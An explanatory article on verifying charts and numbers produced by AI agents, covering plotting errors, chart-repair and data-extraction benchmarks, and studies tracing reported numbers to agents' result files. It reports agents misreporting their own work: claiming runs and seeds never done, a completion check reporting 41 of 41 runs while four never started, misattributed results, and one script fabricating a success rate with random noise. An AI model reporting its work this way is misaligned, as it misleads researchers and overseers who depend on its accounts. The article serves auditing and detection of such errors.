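When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025, it showed a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, the earlier model o3 scored 69.1% and the older GPT-4o scored 30.8%. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out the same day that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and that a bar labeled 52.8% was taller than both. If the bars for GPT-5 and GPT-4o were drawn to the same scale, GPT-5's bar was 2.4 times as high as o3's, although its score was only 8% higher.

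Another chart compared how often the models deceived users about coding tasks. The labels were 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was roughly three times as high, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. o3's 47.4% is 2.9 times that, so GPT-5's bar had been right and its label wrong. In the SWE-bench chart, the label was right and the bar was wrong. Comparing a bar with its label can show that one of them is wrong, but finding out which requires the original result.

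Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who blamed mistakes by tired people working late. Altman did not say who had drawn the charts or what software they had used. PC Gamer suspected that GPT-5 had drawn them but had no evidence.

A correctly drawn bar may not show that some tasks were left out. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports in a note that OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on those tasks is about 357 successes. Over all 500, its score would be 71.5% if it failed the other 23 and 76.1% if it solved them. The 74.5% reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 is within that range, so the chart can't establish which model was better.

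### Reading the values back out of a chart

A plotting library such as Matplotlib keeps each chart in memory as a figure object, which holds the height of every bar, the text of the title, labels and legend, and the limits of the axes. A script can read these properties and compare them with the source table, which is more reliable than judging the image by eye.

Suppose an invented evaluation gives two models 16 short questions and 16 questions about long documents, and repeats each question ten times. An agent saves this table:

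| Model | Questions | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | short | 80 | 5 |
| Model A | long | 40 | 6 |
| Model B | short | 70 | 6 |
| Model B | long | 55 | 24 |

It then draws the chart with this code:

```python
x = np.arange(2)
ax.bar(x - 0.2, [80, 40], 0.4, yerr=[5, 6], label="Model B")
ax.bar(x + 0.2, [70, 55], 0.4, yerr=[6, 24], label="Model A")
ax.set_xticks(x, ["short", "long"])
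ax.set_ylabel("Average score (%), with standard error")
ax.legend()
```

The chart has two errors. The names in the legend are swapped, so Model A appears to be better on long documents. The error bar of 24 points is also wrong. The agent recalculated that row after repairing a file and used `std()` instead of `sem()`, so the bar shows the standard deviation. The standard error is 24 / √16, or 6 points.

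The following check reads the chart back. It finds each bar's name by matching the bar's color with the legend:

```python
from matplotlib.container import BarContainer

legend = ax.get_legend()
names = {key.get_facecolor(): text.get_text()
         for key, text in zip(legend.legend_handles, legend.get_texts())}
ticks = [t.get_text() for t in ax.get_xticklabels()]

drawn = {}
for bars in ax.containers:
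    if isinstance(bars, BarContainer):
        lines = bars.errorbar.lines[2][0].get_segments()
        for tick, bar, line in zip(ticks, bars, lines):
            error = (line[1][1] - line[0][1]) / 2
            drawn[names[bar.get_facecolor()], tick] = (bar.get_height(), error)
```

The next table compares the results with the saved table and with a fresh calculation from the log:

| Model and questions | Saved table | Chart | Chart with corrected legend | Recomputed from the log |
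|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 80 ± 5 | 70 ± 6 | 80 ± 5 | 80 ± 5 |
| A, long | 40 ± 6 | 55 ± 24 | 40 ± 6 | 40 ± 6 |
| B, short | 70 ± 6 | 80 ± 5 | 70 ± 6 | 70 ± 6 |
| B, long | 55 ± 24 | 40 ± 6 | 55 ± 24 | 55 ± 6 |

All four rows of the original chart differ from the saved table, and each model has the other's values, so the cause is easy to see. Once the legend is right, everything matches, including the wrong error bar, because the chart correctly reproduces a faulty table. Only the recomputation exposes that error:

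```python
per_item = log.groupby(["model", "questions", "item_id"])["score"].mean()
per_item.groupby(level=["model", "questions"]).sem()
```

The check would miss the swapped legend if it compared the numbers without the names, since the chart and the table both contain 40, 55, 70 and 80. It could also miss the error if it read the name stored with each bar instead of the printed legend. When a script passes a list of names directly to `ax.legend()`, the legend shows the new names, but the names stored with the bars don't change.

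The axis limits need a separate test, because a bar's stored height stays the same when part of the bar is cut off. Suppose two models score 70% and 72% and the axis starts at 69%. The visible bars are then 1 and 3 points high, so the second model looks three times as good. For a bar chart, the script can require that the axis includes zero and extends beyond the longest error bar:

```python
low, high = ax.get_ylim()
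assert low <= 0
assert high >= max(height + error for height, error in drawn.values())
```

An axis label is harder to test automatically. A script can check that the label matches an expected text, but a person has to decide whether "accuracy" is the right name for the numbers in the column.

### How well agents repair charts

Liu, Kahirov and colleagues (2026) tested in *VisAudit* whether AI agents can do this kind of checking. They took 854 correct charts, each with its plotting code, its source table and a written summary of what it should show. A language model then planted errors in the code, except for axis-range errors, which a fixed program inserted. The table and the summary stayed correct. This produced 1,900 faulty charts, of which 400 had one error, 900 had two and 600 had three. Another 300 charts had no errors.

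An agent could read the files, change the code, run it, look at the result and decide when to stop. It faced three tasks:

- **Named error:** The instructions described what was wrong, for example that two legend entries were attached to each other's series.
- **Unnamed error:** The instructions said only that at least one thing was wrong.
- **Open check:** The chart might be faulty or correct, and the agent had to leave it alone if it was correct.

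Liu and colleagues scored the agents by extracting properties from the figure, as in the example above, and comparing them with those of the original chart:

repair = altered properties restored / all altered properties

preservation = unaltered properties kept / (unaltered properties + newly added properties)

A chart counts as fully repaired only if its repair score is 1. If two legend labels are swapped and the agent corrects only one, the score is 0.5. Text comparisons ignore capitalization and extra spaces, while numbers must agree to about one part in a billion. A researcher whose table contains rounded values would need a looser limit.

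| Model | Full repair, error named | Full repair, error unnamed | Full repair, open check | Correct charts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0% | 47.4% | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1% | 45.6% | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% | 39.7% | 35.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.7% | 36.8% | 41.1% | 32.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 30.8% | 32.9% | 61.0% |
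| Qwen3-VL 235B | 60.2% | 27.7% | 26.4% | 72.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 35.1% | 25.1% | 26.4% | 33.0% |

Gemini did best on unnamed errors but fully repaired fewer than half of the charts overall. It fully repaired 60.5% of charts with one error and 39.7% of charts with three. The test did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which might do better.

The repair score covers only the properties that the planted error altered, so a chart can count as fully repaired even if the model damaged something else. Gemini left everything else unchanged in 79.0% of the charts with unnamed errors. If that figure and its full-repair rate cover the same charts, Gemini fully repaired between 26% and 47% of them without changing anything else.

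Qwen left the highest share of correct charts unchanged but was among the weakest at repairs. An agent that never edited anything would score 100% on the first measure, so that score means little without the repair rate.

Gemini edited the code of 36% of the correct charts, and about 21% of the correct charts had a property changed. In most projects, correct charts would be far more common than in this test. Suppose 10 of 100 charts have one error each. At its rates in the open check, Gemini would fully repair about 6 of the 10 and change about 19 of the 90 correct ones. A researcher who uses such an agent should extract the figure's properties before and after the edit and review every difference.

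### Which errors the agents missed

The next table covers the 400 charts with a single error. The two middle columns are averages over the seven models:

| Planted error | Full repair, named | Full repair, unnamed | Gemini, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong title | 91% | 91% | 92.5% |
| Two series drawn with each other's values | 79% | 65% | 75.0% |
| Axis label names the wrong quantity | 66% | 65% | 70.0% |
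| Axis range cuts off a value | 75% | 56% | 50.0% |
| Two legend labels swapped | 70% | 56% | 60.0% |
| One series missing | 78% | 55% | 77.5% |
| One plotted value changed | 68% | 53% | 55.0% |
| Color contradicts the summary | 58% | 42% | 52.5% |
| Legend missing | 68% | 33% | 45.0% |
| Wrong type of chart | 38% | 31% | 40.0% |

Wrong titles were easy to repair, partly because the summary had to state the correct title word for word. A missing legend was much harder to repair when the instructions didn't mention it, perhaps because nothing visible in such a chart is false. The wrong type of chart was hard to repair even when the instructions named the error. Changing bars into a line can remove settings such as bar width, and the agent may have had no way to recover their exact values. Some of these failures may therefore be due to the strict scoring.

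Each type of error has only 40 charts, so a model's rate on one type has a standard error of about 8 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. Gemini's rates on the ten error types average 61.75%, but the paper elsewhere gives 60.5% for the same 400 charts, a difference of five charts.

The planted errors also cover only part of what can go wrong. None involves error bars, so the test includes nothing like the standard deviation in the invented chart. The axis-range errors hide data points rather than start a bar chart above zero. The language model changed plotted values by multiplying them by 0.45, 1.6 or 2.25, so the test can't show whether agents would notice a slip from 70.0 to 71.0.

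### What the agents relied on

Liu and colleagues repeated the task with unnamed errors while withholding one of the files. They did this for two models:

| File withheld | Gemma, full repair | Qwen, full repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| Source table | 38.8% | 24.5% |
| Summary | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| Plotting code | 9.4% | 10.2% |

Without the code, the agents had to redraw the whole chart, and they kept all the unaffected properties in fewer than 1% of cases. Withholding the table had little effect, but this is weak evidence that a table is unnecessary. Titles, colors and chart types can be wrong without contradicting any number. The typical table also had only 13 rows, and the typical summary, at 285 words, was long enough to repeat many of the values.

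Researchers rarely have such a summary. If the agent that drew the chart also described it, the description may contain the same mistake. The results without the summary, 13.1% and 9.4%, may therefore be closer to what these two models would achieve in practice. They may also be too low, since some planted errors, such as a wrong color, can be impossible to recognize without the summary.

### Good-looking charts with wrong numbers

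VisAudit tests only the step from a correct table to a chart. *DeepChart* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also tests how models obtain the numbers. Its 1,482 tasks use scientific papers, company filings and market reports. In a typical task, a model must find numbers in several annual filings, calculate a financial ratio for each year and plot the ratios.

The model first writes a script that saves to a file both the numbers taken from the documents and those calculated from them. It then receives this file and writes the plotting code. The researchers can therefore tell whether an error arose in finding the numbers, calculating with them or drawing the chart.

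They scored both sets of numbers with F1, which combines the share of saved numbers that are correct with the share of required numbers that the model found. A perfect score is 1. Another model answered yes-or-no questions about the image, such as whether the right bar was the tallest. The averages below cover eight models for each type of document:

| Documents | F1, numbers found | F1, numbers calculated | Image questions passed |
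|---|---|---|---|
| Data from scientific papers | 0.69 | 0.24 | 41% |
| Relevant tables from company filings | 0.39 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Complete company filings | 0.17 | 0.14 | 27% |
| Market reports, as page images | 0.15 | 0.28 | 45% |

With the scientific papers, the models found most of the numbers but got most of the calculations wrong. On the market reports, Gemini 3 Pro produced a chart in 98% of cases and passed 74% of the image questions, but its F1 was only 0.20 for the numbers it found and 0.45 for those it calculated. The image questions could not detect these errors because the instructions for writing them ruled out questions about exact values.

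Tang and colleagues conclude that charts that look plausible are often based on wrong data. The averages support this only in part, because an F1 score and a pass rate measure different things and can't be compared directly. A model can also score low on the numbers it found because it saved too few of them, and the reference lists for the market reports contain 622 numbers on average. This could explain why models scored higher on the calculated numbers than on the source numbers used to calculate them.

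The length of complete filings explains part of the decline. The filings average about 700,000 tokens, and the test program shortened any text that exceeded a model's limit, so some models may never have received the numbers they needed. Most of the models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The F1 scores don't account for the names attached to the numbers. If a model swapped the names on Model A's and Model B's results, it would still get a perfect score. A researcher who uses the same kind of file should compare each name together with its value.

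A chart may match its table exactly but use the wrong table. In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) had eight models draw charts from Dutch official statistics. The main difficulty was finding and processing the right data. A search program selected a table for each of 25 questions. It ranked the intended table first only 36% of the time, although the tables it chose instead often contained similar data.

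### Saving the data behind a figure

A plotting script can save a record of how it turned the data into a chart. In *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (Poličar, Pevcin and Zupan, 2026), the generated code has to list the variables in each chart, any filters, transformations and averages it applied, and the number of rows it used. A language model then inspects the image and sends the code back if it finds a serious problem.

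The inspection rejected 725 of 2,228 charts, about a third, because serious problems remained after three attempts at correction. The most common problems were low contrast, overlapping points, unreadable axes and unclear legends. Comparing a chart's values with a table would miss such problems because the numbers behind an unreadable chart can be correct. Poličar and colleagues note that their inspection does not guarantee correct data.

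For the invented chart, the script could save the plotted table and a short record next to the image:

```python
table.to_csv("figure_2.csv", index=False)
per_item.to_csv("figure_2_questions.csv")
record = {
    "source": "log.jsonl",
    "filters": "none",
    "rows": {"answers": len(log), "question averages": len(per_item),
             "bars": len(table)},
    "averaging": "ten runs per question, then 16 questions",
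    "error bars": "standard error of the question averages",
}
with open("figure_2.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(record, f, indent=2)
```

The expected row counts are 2 × 32 × 10 = 640 answers, 2 × 32 = 64 question averages and 4 bars. If the script had dropped 20 timeouts, the first count would be 620. The script should count the rows itself, as `len()` does here.

The line about error bars only describes them, and it would have been wrong for the bar that showed a standard deviation. The file with the 64 question averages is more useful because anyone can recompute all four error bars from it without the original log.

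## Real numbers attached to the wrong experiment

A sentence can quote a saved result exactly and still be wrong if the result belongs to another experiment. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often this happens in papers by AI agents. They re-examined the 135 follow-up papers from Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The public release includes the agents' code, logs and result files, so anyone can look for where a reported number came from.

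Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the benchmark's integrity audit. Lee and colleagues attribute the 114 failures mostly to claims about work the agents never did and to numbers that contradict the records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether the unsupported numbers were invented or came from the wrong place, because better record-keeping can prevent only the second kind of error.

### Where the papers failed

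Of the 2,376 integrity verdicts by the benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, 469 were failures. The rates differ widely between types of criterion:

| The paper should… | Failed |
|---|---|
| describe the method that the code used | 52% |
| report numbers that trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| disclose what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| follow the method stated beforehand | 27% |
| make true claims about what the agent ran | 26% |
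| report the older methods' results honestly | 8% |
| avoid selective reporting | 5% |
| contain no hard-coded results (numbers typed into the program instead of computed) | 1% |

In a typical failure, the paper describes something close to what happened. One paper reported 400 rounds of training although the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten seeds although the agent had run nine.

Counting papers instead of criteria gives a similar result. Lee and colleagues found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers and hard-coded results in only two. But they also found false claims of completed work in 68 papers, half of the total. An agent that reports a tenth seed it never ran has made something up, even if it's something small, so the low rate of hard-coded results doesn't mean the agents invented nothing.

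A faulty check can lead to such a claim. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script covered only one. The model then built a completion check from the launch script's list instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

The low rate for selective reporting also covers only cases that left traces in the files.

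### Forty-seven numbers from the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to find out where unsupported numbers came from. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could also search other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A file gives this value for the result that the paper describes | 158 |
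| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a result | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) therefore existed in the agent's files but belonged elsewhere. The sample didn't represent all numbers equally, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The study gives these examples:

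| What the paper reported | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| An average over three seeds | The result of a single seed |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the older method it was competing with |
| An error of 0.144 for one version of a model | The error of another version |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A line in a log saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

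The last example is harder to explain than the others. An agent could easily have confused two methods in the same results table, but it would have no obvious reason to copy a cost multiplier from a timer. The match may be a coincidence, and the number may have no source.

In a large collection of files, a number can easily match something by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues created deliberately wrong values by adding 7 to the last digit of reported ones, which turns 0.4583 into 0.4590, and about 87% of these values also occurred somewhere in the agents' files. An invented number would probably have matched too, and an annotator could then have labeled it "wrong source", so the 89% is weak evidence of misattribution by itself. The examples are better evidence, because in most of them the value comes from a closely related result. The researchers say that only a few matches came from unrelated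 lines but don't count them, so the share of invented numbers remains uncertain.

A "not found" result doesn't prove that a number was invented, either. Some of the six numbers came from earlier publications, and others appear to be quantities the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

### Possible, present and supported

Suppose an agent tests two models on 40 questions. Model A answers 25 correctly (62.5%) and Model B answers 27 (67.5%). A reader who doubts the result reported for Model A can ask whether the number is possible, whether it appears in the files, and whether it belongs to Model A:

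| Reported for Model A | Possible with 40 questions? | In the files? | Model A's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.7% | No | No | No |
| 65.0% | Yes | No | No |
| 67.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 62.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reader can check whether a reported number is possible without any files. With 40 questions, 25 correct answers give 62.5% and 26 give 65.0%, so no whole number of correct answers gives 62.7%. Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced this check for averages of whole numbers in *The GRIM test*. Of the 71 psychology articles they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They obtained the data for nine articles and confirmed a reporting error in each.

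A few lines of Python are enough for percentages:

```python
def possible(percent, n, decimals=1):
    return any(round(100 * k / n, decimals) == percent
               for k in range(n + 1))

possible(62.7, 40)    # False
```

The check works best on small tests. A 40-question test can produce only 41 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, so a randomly mistyped result would pass about 4% of the time. With 500 questions, about half of mistyped results would pass, and with 1,000 or more, nearly all would.

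A failure can also have an innocent explanation. If the model answered the 40 questions in ten runs, the percentage covers 400 answers, and 251 correct answers is exactly 62.75%. A script that cuts off digits instead of rounding would print this as 62.7%. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over a study of smell, in which a critic had treated ratings as single answers when each was an average of two or three. Some of the "impossible" results became possible once the calculation allowed for this.

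Results that each look reasonable can be impossible together. Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, check such combinations for machine learning. In their example, a program looks for 100 positive cases among 1,100. Its reported sensitivity (the share of positive cases found) is 0.81, so it found 81. Its reported F1 score is 0.4894. Since F1 is 2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + false alarms + 19 missed cases), there must have been 150 false alarms. That leaves 931 correct answers, for an accuracy of 931 / 1,100, or 0.8464. A reported accuracy of 0.8474 would be a mistake.

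The program statcheck applies the same idea to p-values. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used it to recalculate more than 250,000 p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. Half of the articles with such results had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and one in eight had a mismatch that may have changed the conclusion. Statcheck allows for rounding. For example, a t-value of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom (a number that reflects the sample size) gives p = 0.055, which seems to contradict a reported "p < .05". But 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

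Statcheck can read only results in a standard format, which excludes most tables. It also doesn't recognize corrections for multiple tests. If Claude's p-value of 0.019 for education and leisure had appeared in an article as the corrected 0.475, statcheck would have flagged it. A 2017 postscript to Schmidt's *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) used a validation sample of 1,120 tests to calculate that only 29 of the program's 48 flags were right. The program missed an estimated 27 errors and couldn't read 435 of the tests. The flags can still be useful to someone who checks each one. According to *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, inconsistencies became much rarer in two journals after they began using the program in peer review.

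None of these checks would reject 67.5% for Model A, because the number is a real result on the same 40 questions. Searching the files wouldn't help either. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. A check has to establish which run, data and calculation produced the number.

### How the checker looks for a source

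Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that attempts this without a language model. It works in four steps.

The program extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It skips other whole numbers because most are counts or years. The evaluation covers only numbers with at least two significant digits. The program saves the 160 characters around each number in the text, and the row label, column header and caption for each number in a table. It then collects the numbers and their labels from the agent's result files. The paper, the code and the agent's notes don't count as evidence, because an agent can write a number in them without running anything.

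**Rounding match.** A value u in a file matches a reported value v with d decimal places if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the program also checks 100 × u, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It ignores matches in raw data, such as long lists of measurements, because a reported average is rarely one of those values.

**Context score.** The program compares the words around the reported number (C) with the words in the label and file path of each match (E):

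score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words shared by C and E, and |C ∪ E| counts the distinct words across both. Long, general labels therefore score lower. The program keeps the highest-scoring match.

**Decoys.** A label may fit by chance, so the program repeats the search with up to ten wrong values, which differ from the reported one by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last digit. It then calculates

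p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + all decoys)

It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the real value must score higher than all of them.

One paper reported that a measure of disorder rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a model. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, just below the cutoff, so the program didn't certify it. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

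The decoys can expose a misattribution when the correct number is close to the wrong one. One invented example is the sentence "Across five seeds, the model kept the correct answer in 71.0% of attempts", where 71.0% came from the first run and the average was 70.0%. The results file labels these numbers `first_run / kept_correct` and `all_runs / kept_correct`. The sentence has seven content words (five, seeds, model, kept, correct, answer, attempts), each label has four, and "kept" and "correct" occur in both. The score is 2 / √(9 × 7), or 0.25, well above the limit. But one decoy, 70.0%, matches the average and also scores 0.25. That raises p to at least 2/11, or 0.18, so the program doesn't certify 71.0%. If the average had been 69.3%, no decoy would have matched it, and the program could have certified the wrong number.

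### What certification is worth

The program certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the limits before labeling any numbers. The program did equally well on papers they had set aside for a final test (27 of 29).

The next table shows what each part of the method contributes. The last column gives the share of deliberately wrong values that the rule would accept.

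| Rule | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| Context score, raw data ignored | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
| Context score and decoys | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

The context score provides nearly all the protection against misattribution. Adding the decoys removed 17 correct certifications and only one incorrect one. But the decoys protect against numbers that match a plausible label by chance, so they would matter more if an agent did invent a result.

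The labels may slightly undercount numbers from the wrong source. When the main annotator labeled 20 numbers a second time, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source". A second annotator agreed with the main annotator on whether 47 of 48 numbers were traceable, but only after the main annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. Both annotators belonged to the research team.

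Certification also doesn't check the quality of the experiment. The program would certify an average that wrongly leaves out 40 timeouts if the results file contains that average.

The program finds only about a third of the traceable numbers, so a missing certificate is poor evidence of an error. It left 126 of the 211 results uncertified, but 80 of those were traceable, so rejecting all 126 would have been wrong in most cases.

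Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed:

- For 13, it found the right entry, but the score was just too low, usually because the sentence contained several numbers.
- For 6, the decoys scored equally well, as happens in tables of similar results.
- For 18, another entry scored higher, often a line in a log or an entry with a general label.

An agent could avoid many of these failures by giving each saved result a descriptive label.

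### Adding a language model

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the text around each number and the three closest matches from the files. They compared it with the program on 129 labeled results that they hadn't used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable:

| Method | Accepted | Traceable among accepted | Share of traceable results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
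| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Claude found almost all the traceable results, and its acceptances were as reliable as the program's, but it was worse at rejecting misattributed numbers. Of the 53 unsupported results among the 211, Claude accepted 19 and the program accepted 7. All 19 had a wrong source, which is the kind of error the check was meant to find. Claude's acceptances were as reliable as the program's in the table because most of the numbers were traceable. In a paper with more misattributed numbers, a larger share of its acceptances would be wrong.

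Combining the program's results with Claude's helps a reader decide which numbers to check first. Numbers that both accepted need the least attention, since 51 of 52 were traceable. Claude alone accepted another 50, of which 40 were traceable, so a person should check these if they matter to the conclusion. A person should check the remaining numbers first. Claude isn't a fully independent check, because it saw only the matches that the program had selected.

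### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on as many of the 135 papers as they could. It produced results for 99 papers with 14,577 numbers. Most of the others had files that were too large. The last column shows how often the benchmark's judge failed the agent on criteria about tracing numbers.

| Agent | Papers | Numbers certified | Judge's criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
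| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 62.8% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 17.3% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 11.5% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 8.6% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 8.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 7.8% | 55.6% |

The researchers conclude that the two OpenAI agents, Astra and Sol, report far more traceable numbers than the others. An alternative explanation is that these agents label their files in words closer to those in their papers, which would make their numbers easier for the program to certify. The researchers reject this explanation because, in the labeled sample, the program certified nearly the same share of traceable numbers for Sol (50%) as for the other agents (49%).

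That comparison can't settle the question. The researchers deliberately drew about 40% of the sample from certified numbers, whether an agent had many of them or few. This brings the two percentages closer together even if the program works much better on some agents' files. The 50% for Sol is also hard to reconcile with the table, because if the program found only half of Sol's traceable numbers and seldom certified others, it could hardly have certified 63% of all Sol's numbers.

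In the labeled sample, 92% of certified and 63% of uncertified results were traceable. If these rates held for every agent, 81% of Sol's results (0.63 × 0.92 + 0.37 × 0.63) and 65% of Fable 5's would be traceable, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 55. This estimate is rough because the true rates probably differ between agents, and estimating them would take a separate labeled sample for each agent.

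Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case. The judge failed it on only 14% of the criteria about tracing numbers, yet the program certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looks at a few prominent numbers, since a paper has only two or three such criteria on average, and that Opus 5.5 gets those right while its other numbers are harder to trace. That explanation may be only partly right, because when they read 14 of the uncertified numbers, some were traceable but came from sentences full of other numbers, while others were calculations that the agent had never saved.

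### When another judge grades the papers

The count of 21 passing papers also depends on the judge. In the regrading of 30 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, using the same instructions and criteria. Opus 5.5 passed seven papers that Astra failed and failed one that Astra passed. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The results on individual criteria are stronger evidence that Opus 5.5 was more lenient, because its failure rate per paper was 5.4 percentage points lower (p = 0.014).

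A judge might favor models from its own company. The results are consistent with this at first sight:

| Papers by agents from | Criteria failed by Astra | Criteria failed by Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% | −2.2 points |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% | −8.6 points |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% | −3.8 points |

Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents in percentage points, but the difference from the other groups could be due to chance (p = 0.16). OpenAI's agents also had so few failures that their failure rate couldn't have fallen by more than 3.5 points. In relative terms, Opus 5.5 reduced failures by almost two thirds for OpenAI's agents and by about half for Anthropic's, so the table doesn't clearly show favoritism.

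Some of the disagreement may be random. Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. The researchers considered it consistent because its repeated gradings of the other four almost always agreed. But in the larger test by Lee and colleagues, it gave the same integrity verdict all four times on only 69% of 52 papers. The rules for combining gradings also differ. A criterion that a judge passes in half of single gradings has only a 31% chance of passing under the benchmark's three-out-of-four rule.

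No human experts decided the cases where the two judges disagreed, so we can't tell from the study which judge is more accurate. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, which makes that order more credible than any particular pass rate.

### Recording the source while writing

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers from their result files instead of retyping them. The agents in the study often inserted computed values through named commands in LaTeX, the typesetting system they used for their papers. A script can write such a command directly from the log:

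```python
rate = 100 * log["score"].fillna(0).mean()
with open("numbers.tex", "w") as f:
    f.write(rf"\newcommand{{\keptRate}}{{{rate:.1f}\%}}")
```

The text then contains `\keptRate` instead of "70.0%", and the number changes automatically if someone corrects the log. This prevents typing errors and outdated numbers but not misattribution, because a script that loads only the first run will insert 71.0% just as reliably.

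The paper therefore also needs a record of what each number is supposed to describe. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose that agents save every claim as a separate record, with a link to the evidence, the exact field and value, and the result of any check. A reader could then list all claims whose value differs from the log without reading thousands of the agent's steps. Nobody has yet tested this design. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) reports that an earlier system, data-to-paper, links the results in its papers to the methods and data behind them.

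A small project can do this with a table. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions, keeps a ledger that gives the file and location for each numerical claim. A program has compared every row with the saved results, although no independent person had yet approved the rows when the paper appeared. For the invented evaluation, one row of such a ledger could look like this:

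| Claim | File and field | Runs included | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model kept the correct answer in 70.0% of attempts across five seeds | `results.json`, `all_runs / kept_correct` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 700 / 1,000 |

A program can test whether the field contains 0.700 and whether the file covers five runs. If the agent had used the first run, the row would list one run and a calculation of 142 / 200, and a reader could see that neither matches "across five seeds".

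## Re-running the code behind AI-written papers

A number can match a saved result even though no experiment produced it. One paper submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI systems as the main authors, reported an 85.5% success rate at reaching a goal within a limited number of steps. But the evaluation script generated this rate by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85. Tracing the number through saved files would lead back to the script's output, and rerunning the script would give a similar rate. Someone has to read the code to see that the script never tested the method.

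*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this case by using a coding agent to read and run the code behind AI-written papers.

### How FabScore reaches a verdict

FabScore works in four stages:

1. The agent lists every number in the paper's tables, every figure, and any further numerical results in the text of the results section. Each entry is one claim. Settings such as the number of training rounds don't count.
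2. The agent compares the claims with the code and saved files without running anything. This settles some of them.
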